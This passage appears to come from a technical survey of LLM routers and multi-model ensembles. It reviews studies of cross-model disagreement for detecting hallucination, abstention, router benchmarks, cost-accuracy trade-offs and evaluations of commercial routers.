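The most useful property of a team, for hallucination, is that it can contradict a model that is consistently wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this directly. They split a model's uncertainty into two parts,

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{own}} + U_{\text{cross}},$$

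where $U_{\text{own}}$ is the average difference in meaning between the model's own answers, and $U_{\text{cross}}$ is how much more its answers differ from other models' answers than from each other. Model A in the canal example has no uncertainty of the first kind and a great deal of the second.

The experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared two answers from each model with ten from a single model, so the total number of samples was equal. Among the 5% of answers on which models were most consistent with themselves, the wrong ones still showed significantly more disagreement with other models than the right ones did. Adding $U_{\text{cross}}$ raised the average AUROC on all ten main tasks, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA.

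They also tested two larger models on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions test hallucination more directly than mathematics or multiple choice. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, still not much better than guessing.

Comparing answers works best when a question has one right answer that different models would phrase similarly. Two good summaries of an article can differ a great deal, so disagreement between them is weak evidence that either contains a fabricated claim. Hamidieh and colleagues found that $U_{\text{cross}}$ detected errors better on datasets where the oracle's gain over the single best model was small, with a correlation of −0.72 across only a handful of datasets. If the models are accurate on different questions, the others contradict the one that answers correctly, and its answer looks unreliable. A router needs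 models with different strengths, so the two methods may suit different pools.

Agreement between models can also help choose among one model's answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each reasoning problem, and other models chose by consensus which one to return. On every benchmark, this beat both a vote among the 12 candidates and a single model acting as judge. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it picked a correct answer whenever the candidates included one. The method may help less with factual questions, such as one about an obscure date, because a reader can often tell that a solution to a reasoning problem is sound just by reading it.

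### Models that challenge one another

A system can also ask models to criticise each other's answers instead of comparing independent ones. An early example, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), uses two such methods to decide when a model should decline to answer. In Cooperate, reviewers comment on a proposed answer, and a judge uses the comments to accept or reject it. The reviewers can be other models, or the same model prompted to act as experts in several subjects. In Compete, other models propose different answers and write a passage supporting each one. In each trial, the original model answers again with one of these passages in its prompt. If it changes its answer in most trials, the system declines, on the theory that a model that has learned a fact will keep its answer.

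They tested Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT on four datasets. In 9 of the 12 combinations, one of the two methods gave the most trustworthy answers, measured as the share of released answers that were right. But a system can score well on that measure by answering very little. The published scores for ChatGPT on MMLU imply these outcomes per 100 questions:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
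|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Decline if ChatGPT's own samples disagree too much | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| Cooperate, with ChatGPT as every reviewer | 54 | 10 | 36 |
| Cooperate, with other models as reviewers | 50 | 14 | 35 |
| Compete | 32 | 2 | 66 |

Compete removed nearly all the wrong answers, but it also withheld 38 right ones. If each wrong answer loses $L$ points, Compete scores best of the five systems only when $L$ is above about 2.5. Below that, the best system is always one that uses ChatGPT alone. Using ChatGPT for all the reviews also worked better than using the other two models on three of the four datasets, probably because those two were weaker. The models are now several generations old, but the result fits later evidence that adding weak models to a strong one helps little.

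### When models agree on a wrong answer

Voting relies on models making different errors but agreeing when they are right, so it fails when they share a misconception. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a question on which most of the models confidently repeated a myth in similar words, while two gave cautious, truthful answers. A simple vote would have returned the myth. A trained selector chose the cautious answers, partly because the others did not justify their claim. However, such a selector needs its own training data.

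*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* mainly measures how often a model is right when its repeated answers to a question match. For 77% of its results on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller part of the audit compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions.

| Claude model | Both it and GPT-4.1 wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
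|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | about 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | about 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | about 3 |

The chance figures allow for each model's tendency to choose some option letters more than others. The excess for Opus could still be luck, since it is based on 12 questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). GPT-4.1 and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on 10 questions, so at least a third of their shared answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of all the questions, so agreement was useful but unreliable evidence that an answer was correct. These figures are rough because there were so few questions. Some of the errors may also be in the answer key, since all four models chose D on a question whose listed answer is B.

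How much agreement proves depends on $E$, the chance that two models' answers match when both are wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{P(\text{both wrong})\,E}{P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong})\,E}.$$

In the earlier two-model example, each model is wrong on 30% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both models are therefore right on 59.5% of questions and both are wrong on 19.5%.

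| $E$ | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 33% | 9.8% |
| 60% | 16.4% |

The last row uses the average match that Kim, Garg and colleagues found on Helm's multiple-choice questions. Free-text answers may often be closer to the first row, because two models that invent a birthday independently will rarely pick the same one. So agreement may be stronger evidence about obscure facts than these multiple-choice studies suggest, though it may be weaker evidence about popular myths.

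Models that exchange views before voting can still agree on a wrong answer, and their votes are no longer independent, which makes the result less informative. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims after exchanging views. The paper recommends testing models in pairs on claims known to be false before using them in a group. The models it tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

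### When a team is worth its price

If accuracy is the only goal, querying several current models is usually not worth the extra cost. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions in September 2026. A vote among all 12 scored 88.0%, no better than the single best model's 88.3%, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best team of four scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the single model's price, but this overstates the gain because the researchers picked the team after seeing the results. All 12 models were wrong on only 3.5% of the questions, so voting missed most of the gain possible from always choosing a correct answer when at least one model gave it.

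The four-model team's extra 1.1 points amount to about 34 more right answers, which together cost about $12, or some 37 cents each. The best model alone supplied right answers at about a fifth of a cent each, so an operator of a free chatbot would not pay for the team's extra answers. A hospital might, if it could identify such a team in advance.

A router is cheaper than combining several models' answers, but not necessarily more accurate. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) compared learned routers with several ways of combining answers on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The best average came from multiplying the probabilities that all the models assign to each option. This method scored 80.3% with small models and 86.7% with medium-sized ones, while the oracles scored 92.9% and 95.4%. It needs access to those probabilities, which providers of the leading models often restrict.

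The case for using a team of models is stronger when the system is allowed to decline to answer. In the same two-model example, suppose the system asks both models and answers only if they agree, with $E$ at 60%. The router in the table picks correctly on 60% of the questions where its choice matters.

| System | Calls per question | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 1 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
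| Router | 1 | 72.1 | 27.9 | 0 |
| Both models, answering only if they agree | 2 | 59.5 | 11.7 | 28.8 |

The router gives more right answers, and the team gives less than half as many wrong ones. Leaving aside the cost of calls, the team scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.8 points. But the difference is partly due to the team being able to decline to answer, which the router can't do. When used to check the first model's answers, the second model flags 61% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. If a trained filter on the first model can do better for less than the cost of a second call, the team is unnecessary.

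It is cheaper to ask a second model only some of the time. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest doing so when the first model is uncertain, which would avoid most of the extra calls. Hamidieh and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in that rule, because a second model is especially informative about answers that the first model gives consistently. An operator concerned mainly with confident falsehoods could instead choose prompts by how much harm an error could do, asking two or three similarly capable models about a drug dose, for example, and leaving other prompts to a router.

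## What benchmarks show about accuracy and cost

Researchers usually judge a router by how many questions it gets right and how much it costs to run. Routers can save money, but they seldom beat the single best model by much, and all of them fall far short of the oracle.

### How researchers score routers

Most router tests use stored results instead of calling models. Researchers keep a record of every model's answers, grades and costs, like the one used to train routers but for prompts kept out of training. The router picks a model for each prompt, and researchers look up that model's stored grade. This lets them compare dozens of routers on the same answers. They can also easily calculate results for the single best model and the oracle, because the record covers every model.

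Many routers have a setting, such as the λ in the usual selection rule, that trades accuracy for cost. Changing it produces a curve of accuracy against cost instead of a single score. The ends of the curve are often uninformative, since almost any router can be cheap by always calling the cheapest model. The random-mix baseline provides a point of comparison for the middle. It picks between two models at random, in proportions that match the router's cost.

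Suppose a small model answers 70% of prompts correctly at 0.2 cents each, and a large one answers 85% at 1.2 cents. If a random mix sends a share $x$ of the prompts to the large model, its expected results are

$$\text{accuracy} = 70\% + 15x \text{ points}, \qquad \text{cost} = 0.2 + x \text{ cents}.$$

| System | Cost per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.2 cents | 70% |
| Router A | 0.6 cents | 75% |
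| Random mix, 40% to the large model | 0.6 cents | 76% |
| Router B | 0.6 cents | 79% |
| Large model | 1.2 cents | 85% |

Router A keeps 88% of the large model's accuracy at half its price, one point less than choosing models at random keeps at the same price. Router B beats random choice by three points.

Chen used this baseline to test a cascade in which GPT-5-nano answered first and Claude Opus 4.8 took over when five samples from the small model disagreed too much. On prompts not used to set the threshold, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than a random mix of the same cost. In a further test, Chen added noise to the agreement check until it was barely better than chance, and the advantage shrank from 12.1 points to 1.2. The advantage therefore came from the check rather than from having two models.

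To compare routers across different pools, it helps to express a router's gain over the single best model as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\text{share of the oracle's gain} = \frac{\text{router} - \text{single best}}{\text{oracle} - \text{single best}}.$$

A share of 0% means the router is as accurate as the single best model, and a negative share means it is less accurate.

These scores usually leave out delay. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated response times for two models with similar accuracy and cost on a tool-use test, at about 32 seconds for one and 262 seconds for the other.

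### The main benchmarks

RouterBench, released in 2024, is an early and widely used collection of stored answers from 11 language models. These include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first two generations of Claude, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The prompts come from tests of common sense, academic knowledge, arithmetic, programming and conversation, and from real user queries that models answer using retrieved documents.

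RouterArena, from 2025, tests complete routing systems, each with its own models, and reports only overall results. Li and colleagues point out that a system can therefore score well because it has better models rather than because it chooses among them better. Researchers also can't use RouterArena to develop new routers, because it doesn't provide results for each prompt.

Li and colleagues built LLMRouterBench to give every router the same models to choose from. It has one pool of 20 small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and another of 13 larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Collecting and grading the larger models' answers cost $2,772. Newer models have since overtaken all 13 larger models, but those 13 are much closer to current models than the ones in RouterBench are.

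| Benchmark | Prompts | Model pool |
|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | about 36,500 | 11 models, led by GPT-4 |
| RouterArena | 8,400 | Different for each system |
| LLMRouterBench, small models | 11,480 | 20 models |
| LLMRouterBench, large models | 12,446 | 13 models |
| Nine-by-30k | 31,027 | 9 models |
| xRouteBench | 4,767 | 18 open models |

Lu and colleagues created Nine-by-30k for the study described next, and Feng and colleagues created xRouteBench to accompany their routing library.

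### Twenty-one routers with similar accuracy

Papers that introduce routing methods usually report better results than earlier methods, but they use different models, prompts and training data. Lu and colleagues tested 21 methods on the same five benchmarks, with up to six text encoders for each method. They tuned every combination on separate validation prompts and set the cost weight to zero, so that the routers were optimized only for accuracy.

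The table averages each method over the encoders. The last column gives the distance from the best router to the oracle.

| Benchmark | Models | Best router | Nearest-neighbour router | Spread of the top five | Gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 0.04 points | 11.3 points |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.07 points | 14.3 points |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 0.23 points | 12.7 points |
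| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.9% | 86.8% | 0.21 points | 11.1 points |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5% | 67.2% | 0.52 points | 30.5 points |

The top five methods were within 0.22 points of one another on average, and none of the differences that the researchers could test was statistically significant. The nearest-neighbour router, which only looks up similar past prompts, was second overall. The best individual combinations of method and encoder were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Some methods did much worse than the leaders, so the choice of router matters mostly for avoiding a bad one.

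The result was similar when the score included cost. On Nine-by-30k, the top five methods differed by an average of 0.18 points on a 100-point scale that combines accuracy and cost.

Two routers could pick different models on up to 70% of prompts, depending on the benchmark, but neither was right much more often than the other. When two routers disagreed on Nine-by-30k, exactly one of the two chosen models was right in about 14.5% of cases, and one router's net advantage over the other was typically 1.1 points. Combining several such routers might therefore help, but it would require predicting which router to trust on each prompt.

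### Why the routers miss correct answers

Lu and colleagues attribute the plateau to routers mostly learning which models are good overall. The routers therefore keep choosing the strong models, even on prompts that only a few other models can answer. To measure the effect, the researchers looked separately at hard prompts, defined in the smaller pools as those that at most three models answer correctly.

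Their figures for Nine-by-30k, averaged over 12 routers, imply roughly the following results per 1,000 prompts.

| Models that answer correctly | Prompts | Wrong answers from the router |
|---|---|---|
| None of the nine | 170 | 170 |
| One to three | 140 | 93 |
| Four or more | 690 | 50 |

No router can improve the first row. The other two rows account for the 14-point gap to the oracle, and nearly two thirds of that gap comes from the 140 hard prompts. Across the five benchmarks, hard prompts caused 53% to 81% of the gap, and routers picked a wrong model on them 5 to 12 times as often as on easier ones.

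On the hard prompts in Nine-by-30k, which only one, two or three of the nine models answer correctly, the nearest-neighbour router was right 34% of the time. Choosing a model at random would be right between 11% and 33% of the time, depending on how many of the prompts fall into each group. The router was not much better than chance on the prompts where its choice mattered most.

Another test checks whether a router ranks a model that answers a prompt correctly above one that answers it wrongly. Guessing would succeed half the time. On Nine-by-30k, the nearest-neighbour router succeeded 66.5% of the time, and 11 other routers ranged from 63.7% to 66.7%. The more elaborate methods had learned almost nothing beyond what a lookup of similar prompts provides.

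The oracle's score could benefit from luck, because a weak model sometimes gets an answer right by chance. To test this, the researchers collected ten new answers from each of the nine models and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so most of the gap reflects stable differences between the models, which a better router could in principle exploit.

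The routers might have needed more training. Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 prompts to 302,000, each with grades for all nine models. They also tried a text encoder three times as large and fine-tuned the encoder for routing instead of leaving it fixed. The table gives the average gain for eight routers.

| Change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 points |
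| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.42 points |
| More data | 0.47 points |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 points |
| All three | 1.24 points |

Individual routers gained 0.31 to 2.13 points, but after all three changes they averaged 69.4%, about 13 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the larger training set and encoder but no fine-tuning also reached 69.4%.

The researchers suggest that the prompt alone may not contain enough information, and that routers may need part of a model's answer, which cascades already use. Routers that read an open model's activations also use more than the prompt's text, but the extra information barely helped in NVIDIA's newest pool.

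### Four routers on a newer pool

Chen got an even weaker result with 15 models that were current in June 2026. On 480 prompts from an easy mixture of tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single model at 92.3%, and the oracle scored 96.7%. Chen trained three routers on some of the prompts and tested them on the rest. A fourth router, GPT-5-mini, needed no training. It read each prompt with a short description of every model's strengths and picked a model.

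| Router | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier using words and subject | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% |
| Decision trees that predict whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Classifier that predicts the best model directly | −127% |

GPT-5-mini chose Opus every time, so it scored exactly the same as Opus. The last classifier lost more accuracy than the oracle gained.

The test is too small to rank these routers. Opus was wrong and another model was right on only about 21 of the 480 prompts, and the held-out test contained only some of those. The 95% interval for the simple classifier's share runs from −67% to 50%. The results fit the idea that routing adds little when one model already answers nearly everything correctly, but they can't show that routers also fail on harder prompts.

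### Routers that overpay

A router that hardly improves accuracy can still be worthwhile if it saves money. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found that many routers miss these savings. As they gradually raised the maximum price per prompt, several routers on RouterBench ended up sending almost every prompt to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the equally good models used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the prompts.

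On 94.7% of RouterBench prompts, at least two models with different prices did equally well, so there were plenty of chances to save. To find out why routers missed them, Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into two parts,

$$S_i(x) = \bar{S}_i + r_i(x),$$

where $\bar{S}_i$ is model $i$'s average score over all prompts and $r_i(x)$ is the adjustment for prompt $x$. They then looked at how often the router preferred the more expensive of two equally good models.

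| Type of router | Full score | Average part only | Prompt-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46–49% |
| Pairwise ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 46–49% |
| Nearest neighbour | 78.8% | 94.8% | 46–49% |

The preference for expensive models came almost entirely from the average part, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding about accuracy. A router that relies mainly on GPT-4's strong average performance will call it whenever the budget allows, even for prompts that a much cheaper model can handle.

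The average part also helps the router choose when models differ, so removing it is not a good solution. Lai and colleagues instead trained a router, EquiRouter, to prefer the more accurate model when accuracy differs and the cheaper one when it doesn't. On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched GPT-4's accuracy at 89% of its cost. Five of the seven existing routers in the main comparison did not match GPT-4 at any budget, and the other two needed at least 97.5% of its cost. On three other benchmarks, EquiRouter matched the strongest model at 78% to 95% of its cost. These savings are useful, but much smaller than one might expect from the oracle's low use of GPT-4.

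### Where routing does help

Routing works better when different models lead on different kinds of task. In the large-model pool of LLMRouterBench, GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy, but other models were far better at software repair and somewhat better at factual recall. The most successful router was Avengers-Pro, which uses 64 clusters. At its most accurate setting, it beat GPT-5 by 2.6 percentage points, which Li and colleagues report as a 4% gain relative to GPT-5's score.

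| Test | GPT-5 | Avengers-Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 16.7% | 35.2% | +18.5 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 48.5% | 57.6% | +9.1 points |
| ArenaHard (following instructions) | 69.9% | 75.9% | +6.0 points |
| Average of the other seven tests | 74.9% | 73.9% | −1.1 points |
| Average of all ten tests | 66.0% | 68.6% | +2.6 points |

The gain came from three tests, and the router was slightly worse than GPT-5 on each of the other seven. A router that only identified which test each prompt came from, and used the best model for that test, would have averaged 69.2%. Much of the router's success may therefore have come from distinguishing types of task, such as software repair and mathematics. That is still useful, since people ask for different kinds of help, but it doesn't require predicting which questions a model will get wrong.

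SimpleQA is a partial exception, and it matters more here because it tests facts recalled from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model on it, at 54.5%. Avengers-Pro scored three points higher, so choosing a model for each factual question must have helped somewhat. The oracle scored 85.1%, so routing could still improve a great deal.

Avengers-Pro could also match GPT-5's overall accuracy of 66% at 31.7% lower cost. A random mix of GPT-5 and the cheaper Qwen3-235B at that price would have scored about 62.5%, so the saving was not just the result of mixing cheap and expensive models. Two other routers that chose between GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, HybridLLM (57.6%) and a version of FrugalGPT (59.7%), scored well below GPT-5 alone.

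With the pool of small models, the best router scored 71.9%, while the best single model, Qwen3-8B, scored 68.0%. But two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time on prompts that at most three of the 20 models could answer. Adding more models brought diminishing returns. Even with an oracle router, a few well-chosen models could do better than a larger random selection.

Feng and colleagues report a larger gain. On the general tasks in xRouteBench, the best router scored 80.6%, compared with 70.3% for the largest model in the pool, which their summary gives as a 14.6% relative improvement. This comparison may overstate the benefit of routing, because the largest model is not necessarily the most accurate. Using one of the other 17 models for every prompt might have scored higher.

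Their other results suggest that this is a real concern. Averaged over general tasks, long conversations, images, video and time series, the best router scored 45.5% and the largest model 38.7%. A router that ignores the prompt and chooses by overall rating scored 44.7%, nearly matching the best router, even though it amounts to using a fixed model, at least within each kind of task. On general tasks alone, this rating-based router scored only 64.2%, so the best router had a clear advantage there.

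The routers also helped when several model calls were used on the same problem in different roles, such as planning and checking. Across five ways of organising these calls, the best router averaged 76.5%, compared with 71.5% when the largest model was used for every role.

Routing among models that read images may save more. Ma, Lai and Ye (2026) report in *MMR-Bench* that in some settings a router using both text and images matched or beat the strongest model at about 33% of its cost. A router that used only the text did less well, because a short question can come with a blurred document or a crowded chart. But the overpayment study also used MMR-Bench, and there even EquiRouter needed 88% of the strongest model's cost to match it. The two studies set up their tests differently, so the figures may not conflict, but a saving of two thirds is probably unusual.

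The table shows the main accuracy results on the same scale. Two rows use the best combination of router and encoder that Lu and colleagues found. In those rows, the single best model's score is calculated from their published gaps.

| Model pool | Single best model | Best router | Oracle | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, 11 models | 80.3% | 80.5% | 91.7% | 2% |
| LLMRouterBench, 13 large models | 66.0% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 13% |
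| LLMRouterBench, 20 small models | 68.0% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 17% |
| EmbedLLM, 112 open models | 60.4% | 68.2% | 97.6% | 21% |

All four shares are somewhat inflated because they use whichever router did best on the test, but routers still gained more where no single model dominated. GPT-4 was so far ahead of the other RouterBench models that always choosing it was nearly as good as using any router. The pools with larger gains contained many models of similar strength, some with specialities. NVIDIA's router gained 10.9 points in its older pool of large models, which suggests that better signals can also help when the pool leaves enough room for improvement.

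### What accuracy scores leave out

None of these gains is a measured reduction in hallucination. The benchmarks give each answer a single score for quality, so an abstention usually counts the same as a falsehood. Every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so when one system replaces another,

$$\text{change in wrong answers} = -\,\text{change in right answers} - \text{change in abstentions}.$$

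A router that gains accuracy therefore reduces false answers only if abstentions don't fall by more than right answers rise.

On SimpleQA, Avengers-Pro gave 9.1 more right answers per 100 questions than GPT-5. The published results do not include abstentions, so it is unclear whether Avengers-Pro also gave fewer wrong answers.

| | Right | Abstains (hypothetical) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: GPT-5 | 48.5 | 5 | 46.5 |
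| Case 1: router | 57.6 | 5 | 37.4 |
| Case 2: GPT-5 | 48.5 | 20 | 31.5 |
| Case 2: router | 57.6 | 5 | 37.4 |

The router prevents nine false answers per 100 questions in the first case but adds six in the second, although its accuracy is the same in both. Most routers gain far less than nine points of accuracy, so a much smaller drop in abstentions would be enough to increase their false answers. For example, a router might gain one point of accuracy but move 10% of prompts from a model that declines 30% of them to one that declines 5%. Abstentions would then fall by 2.5 points, and wrong answers would rise by 1.5.

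Claude Sonnet 4 answered only 15.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, the second-lowest score among the 13 models, but the score doesn't show whether it declined most of the others or answered them falsely. In either case, a router trained on these scores would learn to avoid it for factual questions. But if it mostly declined, it could be the best choice for the 15% of questions that none of the 13 models answered correctly, since abstaining was the best available result on those.

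Routing rules that save money can make hallucination worse. The overpayment study counts two models as equally good if both fail on a prompt, and EquiRouter learns to prefer the cheaper one. This rule makes sense for accuracy and cost but not for hallucination, because if the cheaper model invents an answer and the more expensive one declines, the router learns to choose the invented answer.

Lucky guesses are marked correct especially often on multiple-choice questions, which make up much of RouterBench and many other collections. A router trained on the stored grades therefore learns to treat guessing as a strength.

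Several benchmarks include factual questions. SimpleQA supplies 4,326 of the 12,446 prompts for LLMRouterBench's large models, or about 35%. Nine-by-30k includes trivia, search engine queries, and a few questions from TruthfulQA. It also has many questions about supplied passages, which could be used to test whether a model sticks to its source. But Lu and colleagues grade these answers by comparing them with a reference answer, which can't separate an unsupported claim from a refusal or a badly worded correct answer. RouterBench's questions with retrieved documents could also be used to test this, if someone graded the answers for faithfulness.

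LLMRouterBench comes closest to grading abstention. Li and colleagues used SimpleQA's official grading instructions, which sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but they report only accuracy. They have released their data, so if the stored answers are complete, other researchers could regrade them without calling the 13 models again. This would be fairly cheap, since grading accounted for only about $500 of the original cost. They could then calculate each model's wrong-answer rate, the share of questions on which every model makes a false statement, and the number of false answers that each router adds or prevents.

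## Commercial routers: tests and use

Most of the routers in those benchmarks came from research papers, but commercial routers that select a model for each prompt are also available. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six of these commercial routers and found that none beat a random choice between two good models at the same cost.

### A test of six routers

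Several of the routers let the customer favour cost or quality, so the researchers tested 14 settings in all. Their 800 test prompts came from 17 benchmarks in eight equal categories: coding, following instructions, academic knowledge, mathematics, factual questions, office work, tool use, and Humanity's Last Exam. On 25 and 26 August 2026 they sent the prompts to each router and noted which model it picked. They then called that model themselves, so that the same prices and grading applied to every router.

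The six products choose models in different ways. OpenRouter picks the models its users called most often for similar tasks in the past week. Microsoft's Azure router and Not Diamond estimate which model will do best on the prompt. The vLLM Semantic Router, which also contains HaluGate, assigns the prompt to a category and uses the most accurate model in that category. Nadir sorts prompts into two or three tiers, and the customer chooses a model for each tier. Orca is a bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its choices, so the researchers gave it 1,000 practice prompts first.

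For comparison, they used a random mix of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was the most accurate of the 26 models they had graded, and Flash was only 1.6 points behind at 4% of the price. The last column of the table uses an older pair, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ± figures are 95% margins of error.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Accuracy | Points above or below Flash and Opus 5 mix | Points above or below Luna and Sol mix |
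|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $43 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 | −3.9 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $69 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 | −2.9 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | $59 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 | −2.2 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter beta, medium | $9.5 | 73.5% | −7.7 ± 2.5 | −4.1 ± 2.5 |
| OpenRouter beta, high | $24 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.5 | −6.1 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter beta, extra high | $57 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
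| Azure, balanced | $16 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 | −5.1 ± 2.5 |
| Azure, quality | $52 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | −1.3 ± 1.7 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $23 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 | −6.0 ± 2.5 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 2.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | +0.1 ± 2.1 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $120 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Nadir, three tiers | $115 | 80.6% | −1.8 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 2.4 |
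| Orca, adaptive | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | −8.0 ± 2.6 |

Against Flash and Opus 5, only the vLLM router's shortfall is within the margin of error, and that router had the advantage of being trained on the researchers' own training data. Two other gaps, 2.0 and 2.2 points, barely exceed their margins of 1.9. With 14 comparisons, one of those two could easily be due to chance, but gaps of eight to ten points could not.

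A random mix costing $10 per 1,000 prompts, which sends nearly everything to Flash, scored 81.2%. None of the 14 settings scored higher, and 13 of them cost more. A customer who used only Flash would have done about as well as with the best router, at a small fraction of the price.

However, Flash had come out only on 13 August, and some of the routers did not offer it yet. Wang and colleagues compared those routers with Luna and Sol, which came out on 9 July. Against the appropriate pair, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error and the other nine still did worse. The researchers also knew how all 26 models had performed, while a customer would have had to find a good pair without that knowledge. But the customer would need to compare the models only once, whereas a router has to make a new prediction for every prompt.

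One vendor, LiteLLM, got a better result when it tested its own routers. Its *Auto Routing Benchmark* compares two of them with a shuffled control of the same cost, using three Gemini models. At savings of about 58%, a router that compares prompts by meaning answered 82 of 90 exact-match questions correctly, significantly better than the control. A router based on fixed rules answered 71 correctly, which was not significantly better. LiteLLM's test probably measures something different from Wang and colleagues' test. If LiteLLM's control shuffles the router's own choices among the prompts, it tests only whether the router matches prompts to models well. Wang and colleagues' baseline also tests whether the pool contains the right models, so a router could pass LiteLLM's test and fail theirs.

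### Four patterns in the routers' choices

Wang and colleagues looked for the causes in the routers' choices of model. They defined a prompt's difficulty as the share of the 26 models that failed on it, and found that it had little effect on those choices. They compared pairs of prompts that differed in difficulty and that a router had sent to models of different ability. A router that responded to difficulty would usually give the stronger model the harder prompt. Azure's quality setting, the most responsive, did so in only 59% of these pairs, and one of OpenRouter's settings did so in 42%.

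At five settings, prompts with longer answers also tended to go to cheaper models. Prompts that need long answers tend to be harder, so they should go to stronger models more often.

Most routers chose by topic, sending nearly all the prompts from one benchmark to the same model, largely regardless of difficulty. If the mathematics questions in a router's training data are difficult, it may learn to send every mathematics question to an expensive model, including "what is 7 × 8?". Li and colleagues' results for Avengers-Pro suggest that recognising types of task can still help when models differ a lot on some of them, as they did on software repair. The models in this newer test differed less.

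Finally, most of the routers kept too many models. Orca spread the 800 prompts over 96 models, including the long outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that is neither cheaper nor more accurate than the alternatives only gives a router another bad option. Nadir had too few models. It offered only Claude models, and its cheaper tiers used two that were poor value.

To find out how many models are useful, the researchers imagined a router that knows each prompt's true difficulty and sends harder prompts to stronger models. With the best pair of models, this router never scored more than one point below its result with the best pool of any size.

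### Why the usual score rewards three of them

Wang and colleagues blame the first three patterns on how developers score routers. The usual selection rule subtracts a multiple of the cost from predicted accuracy, so it escalates a prompt when the stronger model adds enough accuracy for its price. In the item-response model, if the strong model has ability $\theta_1$ and the weak one $\theta_2$, the strong model's advantage on a prompt of difficulty $d$ is

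$$g(d) = \sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The advantage peaks at $d = (\theta_1 + \theta_2)/2$, halfway between the two abilities, and shrinks towards zero on either side. With abilities of 2 and 0, it is 46 points at a difficulty of 1 but 4 points at −3 or 5.

The test data followed the same curve. The researchers escalated one fifth of the prompts at a time from a weak model, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, to a strong one, Opus 5. Overall accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they escalated the second-hardest fifth than when they escalated the hardest fifth. A router with a limited budget therefore scores better if it leaves the hardest prompts with the weak model.

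Prompts with short answers score well because they cost less to escalate. Suppose the strong model adds ten points of accuracy on each of two prompts, but one answer takes 100 tokens and the other 5,000. Escalating the second costs about 50 times as much for the same expected gain. In the test, escalating the fifth of prompts with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy. That was 1.6 points lower than escalating the hardest fifth, but it cost 1.5% as much.

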